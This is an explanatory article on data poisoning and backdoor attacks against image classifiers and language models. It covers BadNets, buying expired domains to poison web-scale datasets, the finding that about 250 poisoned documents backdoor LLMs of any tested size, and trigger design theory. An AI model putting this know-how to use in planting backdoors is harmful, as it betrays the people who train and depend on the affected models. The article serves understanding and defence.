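# Data poisoning and backdoor attacks: training cost, lost accuracy and reach against fixed models

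## What do poisoning and backdoor attacks do, and how are they judged?

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds or alters training examples so that the machine-learning model trained on them misbehaves. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears when the model's input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. The model then gives the answer the attacker chose, but otherwise works normally. Poisoned data is the best-known way to plant a backdoor, but poisoning can do other damage, and backdoors can arise in other ways.

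Poisoning has been studied for longer than backdoors. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006. Its target was a system that generated signatures for computer worms. Attacks on spam filters followed in 2008, and research on backdoors in neural networks grew rapidly from 2017.

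### A model, its weights and its training

Take a program that looks at a photograph and decides whether it shows a cat or a dog, the example in *DeepPayload* by Li, Hua and colleagues (2021). The program is a neural network. A photograph enters as a long list of numbers, which describe its pixels, and passes through several layers of simple arithmetic. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, write the work of layer $i$ as

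$$a_i = \phi(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

Here $a_{i-1}$ is the previous layer's output, $w_i$ and $b_i$ are numbers that belong to the layer, and $\phi$ is a fixed non-linear function. All the $w$ and $b$ together are the model's parameters, or weights. The last layer gives two probabilities, say 0.93 for "cat" and 0.07 for "dog", and the program reports the label with the higher one.

Training finds the weights. It needs a set of photographs that already carry the right label, and a loss function, which measures how far the network's answer lies from the label. The aim is the set of weights $\Theta^*$ that makes the total loss over all $S$ examples as small as possible:

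$$\Theta^* = \arg\min_{\Theta} \sum_{i=1}^{S} \mathcal{L}(F_\Theta(x_i), z_i)$$

In this formula, $F_\Theta(x_i)$ is the network's answer to photograph $x_i$, and $z_i$ is the label. The sum does not depend on who supplied an example or whether its label is correct, which makes poisoning possible. In practice no one can solve the problem exactly, so a training run adjusts the weights step by step. Gu and colleagues wrote in 2017 that this could take weeks on many graphics processors for a large network.

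The owner then tests the network on a validation set, which is a set of labelled photographs that it did not train on, and puts it to use if the accuracy is good enough. Using the model is called inference, and it runs the same arithmetic on a new photograph without changing the weights. An owner can adapt a finished model to a new task by fine-tuning it, which is a further, usually shorter, training run. A fixed model is a model in use that its owner no longer trains.

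### Three kinds of damage

An attacker who mislabels enough cat photographs in the training data can ruin the classifier for everyone. Vassilev and colleagues call this availability poisoning. In one early attack on spam filters, the attackers sent spam full of words common in legitimate mail, and the filter learned to block legitimate mail too. Such damage is comparatively easy to notice because it shows up in ordinary accuracy tests.

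In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants the classifier to mislabel only one or a few chosen photographs, such as labeling a photograph of a particular cat "dog". Its other predictions can stay the same. The attacker doesn't need to alter the chosen photographs before the trained classifier sees them.

A backdoored model can label any cat photograph "dog" if the photograph contains the trigger. The attacker must therefore plant this behaviour first and later give the model an input containing the trigger. The second step resembles using an adversarial example, an input altered so that a normally trained model gets it wrong. According to Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, the main difference is that an adversarial alteration depends on the model, whereas a backdoor attacker can choose almost any trigger and reuse it on any input.

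This definition does not require poisoned data. Gao and colleagues list six places where a backdoor can get in: the software libraries that developers build on, a hired training service, a pretrained model from the internet, the collection of data, training shared among many participants, and tampering with the weights of a model already in use. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also treats direct changes to the weights as a separate category from poisoned data and attacks at inference. The NIST taxonomy, however, mostly treats backdoors as a form of poisoning, and describes them as the only attacks that require control of both training data and test data. That description fits backdoor poisoning but is too narrow for backdoors in general.

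### The first data-poisoned backdoors

Vassilev and colleagues name BadNets as the first backdoor poisoning attack, but *PoTrojan* (Zou, Shi and colleagues, 2018) cites an earlier "neural network trojan", which Arturo Geigel published in 2013. It combined malicious training inputs with changes to the program code. Later work still followed the pattern BadNets set.

To put a backdoor in the cat and dog classifier, an attacker copies some of the cat photographs, stamps a small red icon on each copy, labels the copies "dog" and adds them to the training set. Training then proceeds as usual. To make the total loss small, the network has to classify ordinary cats as "cat" and stamped cats as "dog", and only the icon reliably separates the two groups. The network therefore learns weights that respond to the icon. The validation set contains no icons, so the owner sees nothing wrong.

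Gu and colleagues first tried this on handwritten digits, with a single bright pixel in the corner of the image as the trigger. They ran 90 versions of the attack, one for each combination of a true digit and a wrong label. The error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network trained only on clean data, and the backdoor failed on at most 0.09 percent of images with the trigger. In a harder version, where the trigger was meant to make the network label every digit as the next one up, it failed on 0.56 percent. The attack still worked when images with the trigger made up only 10 percent of the training set. A larger share made the backdoor more reliable but also raised the error on clean images.

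They then attacked a detector of US traffic signs, using a picture the size of a Post-it note (a yellow square, a bomb or a flower) as the trigger. The detector labelled 90 to 94 percent of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs, depending on the picture. When they stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office, the detector labelled the sign a speed-limit sign with 95 percent confidence.

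The paper's introduction puts the drop in accuracy on clean images at less than 1 percent. That holds when the trigger is the square or the flower. With the bomb, average accuracy fell from 90.0 to 87.1 percent, but accuracy on speed-limit signs fell from 88.3 to 76.3 percent, so the average understates the damage to that class.

In these experiments the attacker runs the training. Gu and colleagues considered a customer who hires an outside service or downloads a finished model. Under their threat model, the malicious trainer can change the weights in any way, including by hand. Part of the effect in this founding work on poisoned backdoors came from such a direct edit. After finding groups of neurons that responded only to the trigger, Gu and colleagues multiplied the weights leading into them, to strengthen the backdoor in a copy that a user would later retrain on Swedish signs. Multiplying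 by 20 lowered the retrained copy's accuracy from 61.6 to 45.1 percent on triggered signs and from 74.9 to 68.3 percent on clean signs.

In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) assumed a much weaker attacker, an insider who can add a few pictures to the training data but knows neither the model nor the rest of the data. The victim trains the model in the normal way. They tested the attack on face recognition, using about 600,000 images of 1,283 people, and aimed to make the system mistake one person for another.

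In the simplest attack, the trigger was a single photograph of a face. Five slightly varied copies, added to the training data under the target's name, were enough to make the system accept every triggered image as the target in all ten repetitions. Accuracy on clean images stayed between 97.50 and 97.85 percent, compared with 97.83 percent for a model trained on clean data.

A trigger that anyone can wear is more useful. With a pair of glasses as the trigger, 57 poisoned images brought the attack success rate to around 90 percent. Those images were fewer than one in ten thousand of the whole set, but the set held roughly 470 images per person, so 57 would be about a tenth of the images under an average person's name.

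Success also depended heavily on the choice of trigger. When Chen and colleagues blended the glasses in so faintly that people would hardly notice them, 57 images were still enough for medium or large purple sunglasses. For large black-framed glasses, the same number gave a success rate of 7.25 percent. The attack was harder still with real glasses. Five friends each posed for photos from five angles, and with 40 poisoned images, the sunglasses worked every time for only two of them.

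### Measuring a backdoor

Two numbers appear in almost every paper on the subject. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs, without a trigger, that the model gets right. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. In the notation of Abbasi and colleagues, with $T(x)$ for input $x$ after the trigger has gone in, and $y_{\text{tgt}}$ for the attacker's chosen label:

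$$\text{CA} = \Pr[f_\theta(x) = y] \qquad \text{ASR} = \Pr[f_\theta(T(x)) = y_{\text{tgt}}]$$

The clean accuracy loss is the untouched model's clean accuracy minus the attacked model's, in percentage points. The survey subtracts in the opposite order, so its losses are negative. The poisoning rate is the fraction of the training set that the attacker controls.

Fewer papers report the false trigger rate, the share of clean inputs on which the backdoor fires. Zou and colleagues measured an early form of it, which they called the "accident triggering rate". They tested each of their backdoors on 1,000 ordinary images, and none fired. But each backdoor responded to one exact photograph, which is about the easiest case for avoiding false triggers, and zero in 1,000 is compatible with a true rate of up to roughly 0.3 percent. In a related test, Chen and colleagues found that the wrong pair of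 glasses never triggered the backdoor.

The following counts are invented. They describe the cat and dog classifier before and after an attack that makes a red icon mean "dog".

| Test images | Number | Untouched model answers "dog" | Attacked model answers "dog" | Backdoor fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats, no icon | 500 | 25 | 37 | 12 |
| Dogs, no icon | 500 | 475 | 475 | 8 |
| Cats with the icon | 500 | 25 | 460 | 458 |

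The untouched model gets 475 clean cats and 475 clean dogs right, so its clean accuracy is 950 out of 1,000, or 95.0 percent. The attacked model gets 463 cats and 475 dogs right, or 93.8 percent, so the clean accuracy loss is 1.2 points. The backdoor fires on 20 of the 1,000 clean images, a false trigger rate of 2.0 percent. The attack success rate is 460 out of 500, or 92.0 percent.

The false trigger rate is higher than the accuracy loss because eight of the accidental firings were on images of dogs, where "dog" was the right answer. A small accuracy loss therefore does not prove that a backdoor seldom misfires. The last row excludes dogs because, with 500 dogs carrying the icon included, even the untouched model would have answered "dog" on half of all the triggered images. That could have been mistaken for the effect of a backdoor. Excluding them matters a lot when there are only two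 possible labels, but hardly at all when there are a thousand.

The last column is also hard to fill in for a backdoor that training has spread through the weights. No single part of the network shows whether the backdoor has activated, so a tester can only compare the two models' answers and look for clean images whose predicted label has changed to the attacker's.

### Four yardsticks

Accuracy figures say little about how hard an attack is to carry out. Li and colleagues proposed four yardsticks for how threatening a backdoor is:

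- how freely the attacker can choose the trigger, with a real object that a camera can see counting for more than a pattern that requires editing the image;
- how reliably the trigger works;
- how much the attack affects the host model, in accuracy and in speed;
- how much effort it takes, meaning both what the attacker must know about the model and what the attacker must be able to do to it.

Attack success rate measures the second criterion. Clean accuracy loss, false trigger rate and any delay in the model's answers measure the third. The other two, choice of trigger and effort, have no agreed unit, so comparisons on them rely on description. BadNets does well on choice of trigger, since almost any object will work, and badly on effort, since the attacker must poison the data and someone must train the model. The list omits whether a backdoor survives inspection. Li and colleagues say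 that evading detection was not their concern, but it may matter to a defender as much as any of the four criteria.

### Three objections to the training route

The usual objections to planting backdoors by poisoning come from researchers proposing other methods. Zou and colleagues proposed adding a few neurons to a finished model and leaving its existing weights unchanged. They compared this method with BadNets and with the Trojaning Attack, another design from 2017, in which the attacker retrains a finished model on data the attacker has generated. They wrote that both need retraining, "which is time consuming". This is an objection about cost, because a poisoned example has no effect until a model is trained on it, and someone has to pay for that training.

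Zou and colleagues also objected that retraining changes the original model's parameters and so affects its error rates. An owner who compares the model before and after might notice the difference. Zou and colleagues said that their own method would not increase the error rates at all, because it does not modify any existing weight.

Li and colleagues, whose attack alters the program around the weights, raise the objection about reach. They consider models that developers have compiled into a compact format for inference and put in phone apps and cameras. They describe the weights of such a model as "optimized, frozen, and no longer trainable". An attacker may be able to get the file, but poisoned examples can't affect the model because it won't be trained again.

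## Why does poisoning need a training run, and who pays for it?

Poisoned examples have no effect until someone trains a model on them, but the attacker doesn't necessarily pay for that training. Often the victim was going to train a model anyway, and the poison adds almost nothing to the cost.

### How training turns poisoned examples into a backdoor

Write $D_c$ for the clean examples, $D_p$ for the poisoned ones and $A$ for the training algorithm. The finished weights are

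$$\theta = A(D_c \cup D_p)$$

An attacker who only supplies data controls only the poisoned data, $D_p$. If $D_p$ never enters the training set, training produces the ordinary model, $A(D_c)$.

Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *Sleeper Agent*, express the attacker's task as one problem nested inside another:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(F(x+p;\,\theta(\delta)),\,y_t)\big] \quad\text{where}\quad \theta(\delta) \in \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_i \mathcal{L}(F(x_i+\delta_i;\,\theta),\,y_i)$$

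The right-hand part is the victim's ordinary training problem, except that the attacker has altered some of the training images by small amounts $\delta_i$. The left-hand part expresses the attacker's goal of having the model assign the target label $y_t$ to images $x$ with the trigger $p$. The alterations $\delta$ appear on the left only inside $\theta(\delta)$, so they can influence the model's answers only through training.

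Wu, Han and colleagues, in *Computation and Data Efficient Backdoor Attacks*, write out a single step of training, and splitting its sum into clean and poisoned examples gives

$$\theta_{i+1} = \theta_i - \eta\Big(\sum_{(x,y)\in D_c}\nabla_\theta\, \ell(f(x;\theta_i),y) + \sum_{(x',y')\in D_p}\nabla_\theta\, \ell(f(x';\theta_i),y')\Big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta\,\ell$ is the direction in which the loss on an example rises fastest, so each training step moves the weights in the opposite direction, by an amount that depends on the step size $\eta$. With the usual classification loss, an example changes the weights more when the model's answer is further from the label.

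To see how this ties a trigger to a label, suppose the cat and dog classifier has just two weights that matter, one for "looks like a cat" and one for "has a red icon", both feeding into the score for "dog". The training set holds 500 clean cat images and 10 cat images with the icon, which the attacker has labelled "dog". At first the icon weight is zero, and the classifier gives each of the 510 images a 7 percent chance of being a dog.

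For a clean cat, the answer is 0.07 too high, so the cat weight moves down by 0.07 units. For a stamped cat, it is 0.93 too low, so both weights move up by 0.93. In total, the cat weight moves down by 35 units and up by 9.3, a net fall of 25.7. The icon weight moves up by 9.3 and never down, because no clean image contains the icon. Over many steps, it grows until it outweighs the cat weight, and the classifier answers "dog" whenever the icon is present. The updates shrink as the answers approach the labels. A real network must first form an icon weight in its earlier layers, but the imbalance between the updates is the same.

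### What "retraining cost" includes

When researchers call poisoning expensive because it needs retraining, they lump several costs together. Someone has to get the poisoned examples into a training set, someone has to design them, and someone has to compute the training run. There is also a risk that no one ever trains on the poisoned data, or that the backdoor fails to take hold, and then the attacker's spending is lost. If $p$ is the probability that an attempt succeeds, the attacker's expected spending per backdoored model is roughly

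$$\frac{C_{\text{access}} + C_{\text{design}} + C_{\text{run}}}{p}$$

where $C_{\text{run}}$ is zero if the victim does the training. This leaves out the chance of getting caught, and it treats repeated attempts as independent, which they may not be. But it separates costs that can differ by many orders of magnitude.

### Getting poisoned data into a training set

Most work on poisoning assumes that the attacker can alter the training set. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, examined whether that is possible and what it would cost. Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images separately, perhaps years after the list was published. Some of the domain names lapse in the meantime, and whoever buys one controls what later users download from it.

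At July 2023 prices, control over 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million captioned images, would have cost 60 dollars a year, or about 0.15 cents for each of roughly 41,000 images. Older datasets were easier to reach because more of their domains had lapsed. But an attacker could have bought control of 0.1 percent of the images in COYO-700M, another large dataset, for less than 1,000 dollars on the day it was released.

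An attacker who buys a domain can replace the pictures but not the captions, which are fixed in the list. Carlini and colleagues tested whether this protects the victim. They looked for suitable captions whose images were hosted on domains that 1,000 dollars would buy, replaced 1,000 of those images in their own copy of LAION-400M, and trained a model on it with 16 graphics processors. The model gave a chosen image the attacker's label in 60 percent of cases. A second test, which tried to make an image filter flag a harmless picture as indecent, succeeded more than 90 percent of the time. These attacks targeted particular images and were not backdoors. They needed only 0.00025 percent of the data, about a fortieth of the share that 60 dollars would have bought.

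Carlini and colleagues bought six lapsed domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests, without serving any images, to see whether anyone still downloaded the lists. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also searched two of the datasets for signs of such an attack and found none.

Attackers can also poison text datasets. Many include Wikipedia, which publishes snapshots on a known schedule. A malicious edit made just before a snapshot stays in it permanently, even if a moderator reverts the live page minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated from 18 months of edit history that such edits could poison the snapshot copies of 6.5 percent of English Wikipedia articles. They made no edits, and they acknowledge that blocks and limits on editing would keep a real attacker well below that figure. One remedy they proposed is to hold each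 snapshot back for a day and apply moderators' corrections before release. They estimated that this would leave a fifth as much vandalism as a five-minute delay.

The 60-dollar figure is several years old and isn't a reliable guide to the current price. The maintainers of six datasets, including LAION-400M, have since published a cryptographic hash for each image, a fingerprint that changes if the file changes. A user who checks the hashes will reject every substituted image, so the attack fails against that user no matter how much the attacker spends.

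Checking hashes also discards harmless images, because websites often resize or re-encode pictures for innocent reasons. In Conceptual Captions, a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million of the original 3.3 million images were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their original hashes, so a user who checked would have discarded more than half of the available images. Three datasets that appeared in 2023, after the first version of the paper, had no hashes. For these, 1,000 dollars would have bought at least 0.01 or 0.02 percent of the images. The weakness remains wherever a dataset lists addresses without hashes or users don't check the hashes.

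### How many poisoned documents a language model needs

How hard it is to poison a training set also depends on how much poison the attack needs. Earlier studies of language models assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data. If attacks needed a fixed percentage, they would get harder as training sets grew. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*.

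The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, a ratio known as Chinchilla-optimal because it makes good use of the available computing power. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of text, which gave eight combinations of model size and data. They then added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in the training data for each combination. They trained three models for each set-up, 72 in total.

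Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random tokens. The aim was to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. This backdoor is fairly harmless, but the researchers could measure it during the initial training, before the model had learned to follow instructions. They counted the attack as a success if perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, rose by more than 50 after the trigger.

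The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, and perplexity rose by more than 200. Results were similar with 500, but the attack failed with 100. Souly and colleagues tested no numbers between 100 and 250, so the threshold for this backdoor lies somewhere in that range. Models of different sizes learned the backdoor at similar points in training, after processing similar numbers of poisoned documents.

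The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them make 420,000 tokens. A common rule of thumb puts the cost of training at six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, two to compute the model's prediction and four to compute the gradient. For the models that saw 20 tokens per parameter, this gives:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken by 250 poisoned documents | Operations in the victim's run |
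|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 4 × 10¹⁹ |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 5 × 10²⁰ |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 6 × 10²¹ |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 2 × 10²² |

The victim's computation grows about 470-fold from the smallest model to the largest, while the attacker's contribution stays the same. A single processor managing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second would need about 590 days for the largest run. The victim would pay for all of that time, including the about 80 seconds spent on the poisoned documents.

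The toy classifier suggests why the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share. Clean text doesn't contain the trigger, so adding more of it does little to undo what a model learns from the poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues found further support in experiments that took less compute, where they resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. At every poisoning rate they tried, from 0.1 to 5 percent, success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on so far.

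The model did need more poisoned examples when Souly and colleagues packed many of them into the same batch, the group of examples that the training algorithm uses for one step. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive steps to learn a backdoor, however many examples each step contains. The learning rate, which controls the size of each step, also mattered. In a fine-tuning test on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, raising it 16-fold cut the number of poisoned examples needed for 80 percent success from 90 to 20.

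The main result also held for fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them and to refuse otherwise. They varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and success again depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's paid service, the switch to German needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to pass 80 percent success, whether the training set held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The required poisoning rate therefore fell from between 5 and 9 percent in the smallest set to less than 0.1 percent in the largest.

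The researchers put the poisoned documents into the training set themselves, so these experiments don't measure what it would take an attacker to get them there. The experiments also don't show that 250 documents full of random tokens would get past a filter that removes low-quality text. Thirteen billion parameters is small for a modern language model, so the claim that the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant for the largest models is an extrapolation. More complex backdoors may need more examples, and later safety training may remove some backdoors.

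### What it costs to design the poison

Gibberish documents and stamped cat images take almost no computation to make. Designing poison takes much more when the attacker wants it to look innocent to a human or to work with fewer examples. The attacker then has to predict how the poison will affect a training run, and usually does so by training a stand-in called a surrogate model.

*Sleeper Agent* is an attack of this kind. To make the classifier label cats with a coloured patch as "dog", the attacker makes faint changes to some photographs of dogs. The photographs keep their correct label and don't contain the patch, so there is little for an inspector to notice. Finding the right changes means solving the nested problem above, and doing so exactly would mean tracing the effect of every pixel through an entire training run. Souri and colleagues replace this with a simpler goal. They adjust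 the photographs to minimise

$$1 - \frac{\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}} \cdot \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}}{\lVert\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}\rVert\,\lVert\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}\rVert}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}$ is the ordinary training loss on the altered photographs, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is the loss that would teach the backdoor directly. The expression is zero when both gradients point in the same direction. The victim's normal training step on the altered dog photographs then moves the weights as the attacker wants.

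Both gradients depend on the current weights, so the attacker needs a surrogate model to compute them. As the attacker alters the photographs, a surrogate trained on clean data becomes a poorer approximation of the victim's model, which will be trained on the poisoned data. Souri and colleagues therefore periodically retrain the surrogate on the photographs as altered so far. They tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, with 1 percent of the training images poisoned. The attack success rate was 63 percent without retraining, 85 percent with four rounds of retraining, and 86 percent with eight.

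In these tests the attacker trained the surrogate once and retrained it four times, at 40 epochs, or passes through the data, each time. That made 200 epochs, 2.5 times the 80 used to train the victim's own model, not counting the work of altering the photographs. When the attacker didn't know the victim's type of network and used a different type for the surrogate, the success rate fell to about 30 percent. Using several types of surrogate together raised it to an average of 54 percent, even when none matched the victim's.

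The cost objection is fair for this kind of poison. It matters little with CIFAR-10, where two consumer graphics cards were enough. But if an attack on the 13-billion-parameter model needed surrogates on the same scale, designing the poison would take 5 × 10²² operations, and the attacker would need more computing power than the victim.

Other attackers use surrogates to choose which examples to poison. An earlier method trained a surrogate on a poisoned set and counted how often it "forgot" each poisoned example, getting it right after one epoch and wrong after the next. The method kept the most often forgotten examples, replaced some of the rest and repeated the process. It ran ten rounds of 30 epochs each, and the total of 300 epochs was ten times the length of the victim's own training run in these tests.

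Wu and colleagues reduced the training this requires by measuring how far the surrogate's output on a poisoned example is from the attacker's label. As in the toy classifier, a large gap produces a large change in the weights. The gap is most informative early, before the surrogate has learned the poisoned examples, so six epochs per round are enough. With more than 15 epochs, the method did worse than choosing examples at random.

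The total falls from 300 epochs to 60. The paper's abstract describes this as "only several extra epochs' computation", but 60 epochs is still twice the victim's run. This training lets the attacker use fewer poisoned images. At the lowest poisoning rate in one set of tests on CIFAR-10, chosen images gave an attack success rate of 94 percent, compared with 86 percent for random ones. Random images still fell slightly short of 94 percent when the poisoning rate was more than 1.5 times as high.

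The attack in *Wicked Oddities* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) doesn't require the attacker to train a model. The attacker supplies the images for a single class, knows nothing about the rest of the data and leaves all labels correct. The network learns little from a trigger on a typical picture of a dog, because the picture already looks like a dog, but on an odd picture the trigger is the easier clue to learn. To find odd pictures, the attacker runs all the supplied images through a public pretrained model and picks those whose representations are furthest from their nearest neighbours.

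On CIFAR-10, with 1 percent of the data poisoned and a simple patch as the trigger, the method raised the attack success rate from 45 to 92 percent. On a traffic-sign dataset, with 10 percent of one class poisoned, the rate rose only from 6 to 11 percent. Pretrained models learn mostly from everyday photographs, which may not help them recognize unusual traffic signs. The method is cheap because someone else has already paid to train the public model, but it works less well when that training doesn't fit the task.

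A cheaper way to choose which examples to poison helps most when an attacker can place only a few, or expects someone to inspect them. At 0.15 cents per image, halving the number of poisoned images saves almost no money, so an attacker who can place images at that price can simply use more of them.

### Who pays for the run

When a victim trains on data from the web, the victim pays for the entire run and would have paid for it without the poison. The attacker pays for access, and perhaps for designing the poison, but doesn't need to own any graphics processors, so the cost objection fails in this case. Even if only one 60-dollar attempt in a hundred succeeded, each success would cost 6,000 dollars on average. However, the attacker can't control when the victim trains, which data the victim filters out or whether the victim uses the poisoned dataset at all, and may never find out what the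 victim decided.

An attacker who fine-tunes a model and publishes it for download has to pay for the training, but fine-tuning is much cheaper than training from scratch. By the same rule of thumb, fine-tuning a model with 8 billion parameters on 1,000 examples, at an assumed 500 tokens each, takes 2.4 × 10¹⁶ operations, or about a minute on the processor described above. With 100,000 examples it would take less than two hours. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned one of their Llama models on just 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, and it complied with 96 percent of harmful requests that contained the trigger. Calling this route time-consuming made more sense when it meant training a large network from scratch, as a malicious training service would. If the attacker starts from a model that is already trained, the harder part is persuading people to download the result.

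The objection is strongest against an attacker who steals a finished model, retrains it and puts it back in place of the original. This attacker pays for the whole training run, though it may again take little computation, and also needs suitable data and a way to overwrite the victim's file. The retraining may also be unnecessary, because someone who can overwrite the file could change the weights directly. Zou and colleagues based their complaint about retraining on this comparison, and it is fair against an attacker with that level of access. It doesn't apply to poisoned web data, where the attacker never touches the model and the victim pays for the training.

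## Why can poisoned data lower accuracy on clean inputs?

Poisoned data can lower a model's accuracy on clean inputs, which might alert the owner. This happens when triggered inputs resemble clean ones, because the training set then contains similar inputs with conflicting labels. If the two kinds of input are easy to tell apart, a flexible enough model can learn the backdoor and lose almost no accuracy on clean inputs.

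### Conflicting labels

Suppose the attacker controls a fraction $r$ of the cat and dog classifier's training set and labels every photograph in that fraction "dog". Let $p(x)$ be the density of clean photographs at $x$, meaning how common photographs like $x$ are among them, and let $q(x)$ be the density of the attacker's photographs at $x$. Among clean photographs like $x$, a fraction $c(x)$ show cats.

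In the whole training set, photographs like $x$ have density $(1-r)p(x) + rq(x)$. Only the clean cats among them carry the label "cat", and their density is $(1-r)p(x)c(x)$. With unlimited data, the best predictor reports the ratio of the two:

$$P(\text{cat} \mid x) = c(x)\,\frac{(1-r)\,p(x)}{(1-r)\,p(x) + r\,q(x)}$$

In an example with $r = 0.1$, one kind of photograph shows a cat nine times out of ten, so $c = 0.9$. If $q = p$, the fraction is 0.9 and the predictor gives "cat" a probability of 0.81, so the label stays the same. If $q = 9p$, the training set holds as many poisoned photographs of this kind as clean ones. The fraction is then 0.5, the probability falls to 0.45, and the predictor labels all such photographs "dog". If $q = 0$, the fraction is 1 and the attack does not change the prediction.

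Rearranging the formula shows when a "cat" label flips:

$$\frac{r\,q(x)}{(1-r)\,p(x)} > 2c(x) - 1$$

For an input with $c = 0.9$ to flip, $q$ must be more than 7.2 times $p$ with 10 percent poison, and more than 79 times $p$ with 1 percent. An ambiguous photograph with $c = 0.6$ flips when $q$ is more than 1.8 times $p$ with 10 percent poison. Poison therefore flips inputs near the boundary between the classes first, and each of those flips lowers accuracy less than a flip farther from the boundary.

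The same inequality limits the total damage. Where a label flips, the share of correct answers falls from $c$ to $1-c$, a loss of $2c-1$, which is less than $rq/((1-r)p)$. Averaging this over all clean photographs cancels the $p$, and $q$ adds up to 1, so the clean accuracy loss is at most $r/(1-r)$. This bound is about 1 percentage point with 1 percent poison and 11 points with 10 percent. A real model can lose more because its data and flexibility are limited.

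Overlap also weakens the backdoor, since the formula applies to triggered cats too. If the trigger is so faint that triggered cats look like ordinary ones, the predictor still labels most of them "cat". The attacker therefore wants triggered inputs to resemble few clean ones.

Some attackers can't change the training inputs. In *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024), the attacker changes only the labels. In tests on CIFAR-10, raising the poisoning rate from 2 to 5 percent strengthened the backdoor and slightly lowered accuracy on clean images.

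### How separation helps

Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, derived bounds for training sets of limited size. Their attacker picks examples at random, adds the same trigger to each and gives them all the target label. The bounds concern the model's risk, which is the average gap between the probability it predicts and the correct one. Write $R_{\text{clean}}$ for the risk on clean inputs, $R_{\text{trig}}$ for the risk on triggered inputs and $R_{\text{mix}}$ for the risk on the poisoned mixture that the model learned from. If the gap is the absolute difference between the two probabilities, the upper bounds are

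$$R_{\text{clean}} \le \frac{R_{\text{mix}} + C h}{1-r} \qquad R_{\text{trig}} \le \frac{R_{\text{mix}} + C h}{r}$$

and the lower bounds are

$$R_{\text{clean}} \ge C_1\, r\, g - C_2 R_{\text{mix}} \qquad R_{\text{trig}} \ge C_1 (1-r)\, g - C_2 R_{\text{mix}}$$

The $C$s are constants, and $h$ and $g$ both measure overlap. The quantity $h$ is the share of clean inputs that lie more than a quarter of the trigger's length from their class average, measured along the trigger's direction, and $g$ is the lowest density of clean inputs in a small region one trigger length from the average. Both shrink if the trigger gets longer or points in a direction where clean data thins out faster.

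A high poisoning rate raises both bounds on the clean risk, and a low one raises both bounds on the triggered risk. Making triggered inputs more distinct from clean ones lowers all the overlap terms, which helps the attacker with both risks. More training data usually reduces $R_{\text{mix}}$ but doesn't change the overlap.

When 1 percent of the training data is poisoned, the upper bound on the triggered risk is 99 times the bound on the clean risk. The true triggered risk may be far below its bound, so the backdoor may still work well.

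Wang and colleagues tested their theory on two classes of points in a plane, with averages 6 units apart horizontally. The points had a variance of 3 horizontally and 0.5 vertically. They used 100 training points, poisoned about a fifth of them, and predicted each new point's label from the labels of nearby training points. They tried triggers of length 1, 3 and 5 in five directions, and repeated the experiment 20 times.

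Longer triggers reduced the error on both clean and triggered points. The trigger's direction greatly affected the error on triggered points, which was lowest when the trigger was vertical, the direction in which the clean data varied least. The error on clean points was fairly stable, but higher when the trigger pointed from the target class towards the other class. Such a trigger moves poisoned points from the target class towards the other class's clean points, while they keep the target label.

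Under the mixture formula, a typical point from the other class keeps a 59 percent probability of its original label when the trigger is vertical and has length 1, so the backdoor fails. At length 3, that probability drops to 0.05 percent and the backdoor works. With a horizontal trigger of length 3 that points away from the target class, the probability is 47 percent, so the backdoor barely works.

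A test on real images showed the same benefit from separation. Wang and colleagues put a square patch in the corner of CIFAR-10 images and raised its pixel value from 15 to 30 out of 255. The attack success rate rose from 87 to 99 percent, and clean accuracy rose from 90 to 93 percent.

For data with a Gaussian distribution, Wang and colleagues proved that the best trigger points in the direction of smallest variance. Its squared length must grow in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training examples. Going from a thousand examples to a million doubles the logarithm, so the trigger must be about 1.4 times as long. The trigger has to grow because they count an attack as successful only if the poisoned model's risk falls as fast as a clean model's as training data is added.

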